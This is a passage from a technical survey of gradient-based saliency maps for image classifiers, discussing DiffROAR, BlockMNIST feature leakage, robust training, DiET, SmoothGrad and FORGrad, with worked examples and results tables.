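The guaranteed range is still short. To keep the error below 10% of the largest predicted change, $\lVert h\rVert$ must be below about $0.2/C$, which is 0.0007 for the standard network and 0.008 for the best one. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a single colour value can change by about a fifth of a step in the standard network and two steps in the best one. These limits use average curvatures, and the bound assumes the worst direction, so the maps may be accurate for much larger changes in most directions. But the bound is useless for removing parts of an image. Blacking out a mid-grey patch of 8 by 8 pixels is a change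 of length 6.9, for which the bound allows an error almost 90 times the largest predicted change, even in the best network.

### DiffROAR: do large derivatives mark informative pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, asked whether the pixels with the largest derivatives are also the most useful ones for telling the classes apart. Their test, DiffROAR, extends ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. First they train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the absolute value of the class score's derivative. Then they make two altered copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels, the other keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, and both set the remaining pixels to zero. They train a new network of the same architecture on each copy and subtract the accuracies:

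$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

A positive result means pixels with large derivatives carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each network and each $k$, and compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones.

| Images | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
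|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | More strongly positive |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

On the house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks were ahead by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Some results were negative, meaning that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest derivatives than from those with the largest. Allowing larger changes during adversarial training made the result more positive on all four datasets.

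Like ROAR, the test measures how much information the altered images contain, not whether the maps are exact for the original network. The positions of the kept pixels can also reveal the class.

### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST so that they would know in advance which pixels matter. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern in every image, a square with two diagonals.

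Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the square changed almost none of the predictions. The standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the square, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit on top in every image, the standard networks' maps highlighted only the digit too. They use the term "feature leakage" for the effect in the first experiment, where the map for one image also highlighted the place where other images have their digits.

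The standard maps are still exact for small changes. A network that has to recognise a digit in either block may well respond to slight changes in both, even if removing the square does not change the decision.

A simplified version makes this easier to see. Each image has ten pixels. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is the class, and all the others are zero. The score

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

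gives the right class by its sign. At the image with $x_1 = 1$, all five pixels have a derivative of 1, although only the first carries any evidence. Shah and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer can end up with the same pattern. The best-separating classifier they construct has equally large derivatives on every block that could hold the signal, and none on the blocks that never do. In this simplified version, gradient times input removes the leakage, since the other pixels are zero. That wouldn't work in BlockMNIST, where the square's lines are bright.

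Robust training can remove it by changing the score. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.35. Lowering all five pixels by that much takes the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the class flips. Now take the score

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\bigr],$$

which ignores any pixel between −0.5 and 0.5. The same attack leaves it at 0.15, so the class stays right. At the original image its gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the others, which is the kind of map Shah and colleagues found for a network trained against changes of up to 0.35.

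A network's gradient is correct for its own score with or without adversarial training. But adversarial training has made the score sensitive only to the pixels that contain the evidence, so readers who treat the gradient map as a map of the evidence are less likely to be misled.

### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

The gradient maps of robust networks often look like the object in the image, while those of standard networks look like noise. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this by splitting the gradient $\nabla f$ into two parts. They treat realistic images, which make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels, as a thin curved surface, or manifold. One part of the gradient runs along the surface, where a small change leads to another realistic image, and the other leaves the surface at right angles.

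For very weak random noise $u$ of strength $\sigma$, the output changes by about $\nabla f^\top u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. If the noise contains only the part that leaves the surface, the average square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f^{\text{off}}\rVert^2$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f^{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2},$$

so a network ignores unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface.

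If two pixels, $a$ and $b$, have the same brightness in every image, the scores $2a$ and $a + b$ are identical on all the images, which lie on the surface $a = b$. The gradient of $2a$ is (2, 0), the sum of (1, 1) along the surface and (1, −1) perpendicular to it. The gradient of $a + b$ is (1, 1), which lies entirely along the surface. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient is 4 for $2a$ and 2 for $a + b$, so training with this penalty favours $a + b$.

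The same argument applies to large networks. The part of the gradient along the surface helps separate realistic images into classes, so shrinking it would raise the loss, while the other part can shrink without raising it. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training works this way and rely mainly on experiments.

In experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, they estimated the surface using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Standard networks were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it. As the robust training got stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it at first stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. This pattern appeared with gradient penalties and other kinds of robust training.

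The researchers measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing them with a picture computed by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The picture shows how to change an image to make it more typical. The similarity was highest for moderately robust networks and lower for those that were less or more robust. The researchers call the three stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible for the given data.

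They also prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient covers only the parts of an image that carry information about the class. With many varied classes, those parts may make up the whole image, since backgrounds are informative too. In that case, even the optimal classifier's gradient map would not single out the object.

### Is a recognisable map a faithful one?

Whether a map is exact for small changes does not depend on how it looks. In the two-pixel example, the correct map of the score $2a$ is (2, 0), not the more natural-looking (1, 1). The comparison with the diffusion model does not test exactness either, because that model contains no information about the classifier. A program that returned the diffusion model's picture as the explanation of every classifier would get a perfect result.

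Someone could also deliberately give a classifier a recognisable gradient without changing its predictions on ordinary images. Recognisability declines in the most robust networks, so it does not always increase with stability. If nobody has manipulated the network, a recognisable gradient suggests that the network responds little to unrealistic changes in the image. But if a network does respond to such changes, its map should show them.

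### Adapting a network to the removals that explain it

Smoothness helps with small changes, but many explanations involve removing whole parts of an image. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) retrain a network to cope with such removals. Their explanation is a mask rather than a list of contributions, and it keeps as few pixels as possible while ensuring that replacing the rest with a uniform colour barely changes the output.

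For an ordinary network, a mask meant to keep only the parts of an image needed to preserve the output may have to keep irrelevant sky, just because replacing it with a patch of flat colour confuses the classifier. Distractor erasure tuning (DiET) starts with a copy of the network and masks that keep everything. It shrinks the masks as far as the copy's outputs allow, then rounds them so that each part is either kept or removed. Next, it trains the copy to give the same output for the masked image as for the full one, and to stay close to the original network's outputs on full images. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller masks.

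They tested it on two datasets in which they had planted the informative pixels. In one, a digit appeared at a random place among small distracting digits and noise. In the other, they added a barely visible patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray. Adding the patch to the pneumonia images instead reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, so the network relied on the patch. The table gives the overlap with the informative pixels, where 1 is perfect.

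| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

The X-ray result is better evidence than the digit result, because we know the informative pixels in the X-rays are the ones the network uses. For the digits, overlap shows only that the mask finds information about the class. When Bhalla and colleagues trained networks to have meaningless gradients concentrated in a corner of the image, the gradient-based methods did much worse, while DiET's masks changed little.

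A DiET mask is approximately correct about the effect of removing everything outside it, but it doesn't show the effect of removing part of what it keeps. In the OR network, keeping either of the two white pixels preserves the score of 1, so there are two equally small masks, and each suggests that the pixel it leaves out doesn't matter. The proof that these masks find the right pixels assumes there is no such redundancy.

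### Smoothing the map instead of the network

All these methods change the network. It is much cheaper to leave the network as it is and smooth its map. SmoothGrad does this with $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \xi_k) \approx \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[f(x+\xi)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a network that averages the original network's scores over the same noise. SmoothGrad therefore describes small changes in the averaged score exactly, up to sampling error, but not small changes in the original score.

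For the saturating network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 1.1$, the gradient is 0. With uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, 40% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.4. If $x$ drops by 0.5, the score falls by 0.4, but SmoothGrad predicts a fall of 0.2 and the gradient predicts no change. If $x$ rises by 0.5, the score stays the same, as the gradient predicts, but SmoothGrad predicts a rise of 0.2. SmoothGrad is less accurate than the gradient at the image itself, but its error is moderate over a wider range.

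Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, smooth the gradient map with a method called FORGrad. They use a Fourier transform to split the map into wave patterns, from broad shading to fine grain, and remove the finest. They choose the cut-off for each network and explanation method by trying to maximise the insertion score minus the deletion score on training images.

Much of the fine grain in gradient maps appears to come from max-pooling. For a block of four values, max-pooling passes derivatives back in a pattern such as (1, 0, 0, 0), while average pooling passes back (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Repeating the max-pooling pattern over the image produces a checkerboard. In a ResNet-50, fine-grained patterns increased sharply at each max-pooling step, even before training, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced them. Layers that move their filters several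 pixels at a time add to the effect.

In a max-pooling network, (1, 0, 0, 0) is the correct answer, although Muzellec and colleagues call these patterns artefacts. Slightly increasing any of the other three values does not change the output, yet the filtered map gives them some of the credit.

Filtering does keep the map exact for certain changes. If $P$ is the filter that removes all patterns above the cut-off, then

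$$(P\nabla f)^\top h = \nabla f^\top (Ph).$$

If the change $h$ consists only of broad patterns, such as a gradual darkening of part of the image, then $Ph$ equals $h$ and the filtered map gives the same prediction as the original gradient. Altering a single pixel does not meet this condition. In tests of the linear approximation, Muzellec and colleagues found that the filtered gradient's error was close to the full gradient's and well below that of an all-zero or shuffled map. They also report that the filtering consistently improved gradient methods on insertion and deletion, the measures used to choose the cut-off.

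### Simpler maps and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, compare the two kinds of smoothing. They measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, the average fineness of its patterns weighted by their strength. A smoothed map implicitly describes a smoother substitute network, and they define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and substitute networks, summed over the data. Since the substitute is usually unknown, their stand-in for the gap is the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient map and the smoothed map.

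The table compares two versions of a plain convolutional network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One version uses ReLUs and the other uses a softplus with $\beta = 0.9$. The values are averages over 1,000 images, in the paper's scaled units.

| Method | Complexity, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Complexity, softplus | Gap, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
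| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Replacing the ReLU with softplus almost halves the complexity of the plain gradient map, a bigger reduction than any method achieves by smoothing the ReLU network's map. The gap is also zero, because the map is the actual gradient of the network in use. In a pretrained ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the lowest complexity (0.133, against 0.263 for the plain gradient) and the largest gap (0.130).

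However, the stand-in for the gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. Mirroring a gradient map from left to right leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the mirrored map would have a gap of zero even though nearly every value would be in the wrong place. Guided backpropagation's gap of zero in the softplus network probably has a simpler cause. The method changes only how derivatives pass through ReLUs, and this network has none.

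It is also unclear how much accuracy the smoother network loses. ReLU networks learned faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy for each dataset to keep the comparison fair. The networks also had no skip connections or batch normalisation, unlike most networks in use.

### Does a retrained network explain the original?

Retraining produces a different network, whose explanations may not apply to the original, even if the two networks agree on all realistic images. In the two-pixel example, if the original score is $2a$ and the retrained one is $a + b$, the retrained network's map gives half the credit to pixel $b$, which the original does not use.

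Bhalla and colleagues found that their adapted networks made the same prediction as the originals on at least 99.5% of the images in each of three datasets. This is good evidence that one network can replace the other, but weaker evidence that both use the same pixels. The X-ray experiment provides stronger evidence of shared pixel use, because a separate test had shown what the original network relied on, and the adapted network's masks marked it.

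The stronger reply is to deploy the retrained network, so that the gradient comes from the model that makes the decisions. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, this kind of training lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point and took up to five times as long. Sarpong and Commey distinguish interpretability, which is a property of a model, from attribution, which divides up a single prediction. Retraining produces a model that is easier to explain, but the objection concerns attribution for a model that already exists.

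A retrained network cannot always replace the original. DiET needs the full training data and the original network, which outsiders rarely have. The explanation network of Møller and colleagues leaves the classifier frozen, so it doesn't put the classifier's accuracy at risk, but it only ranks the pixels. A patient who questions a diagnosis made last year needs an explanation of the network that made it, even if the hospital has since installed a smoother one.
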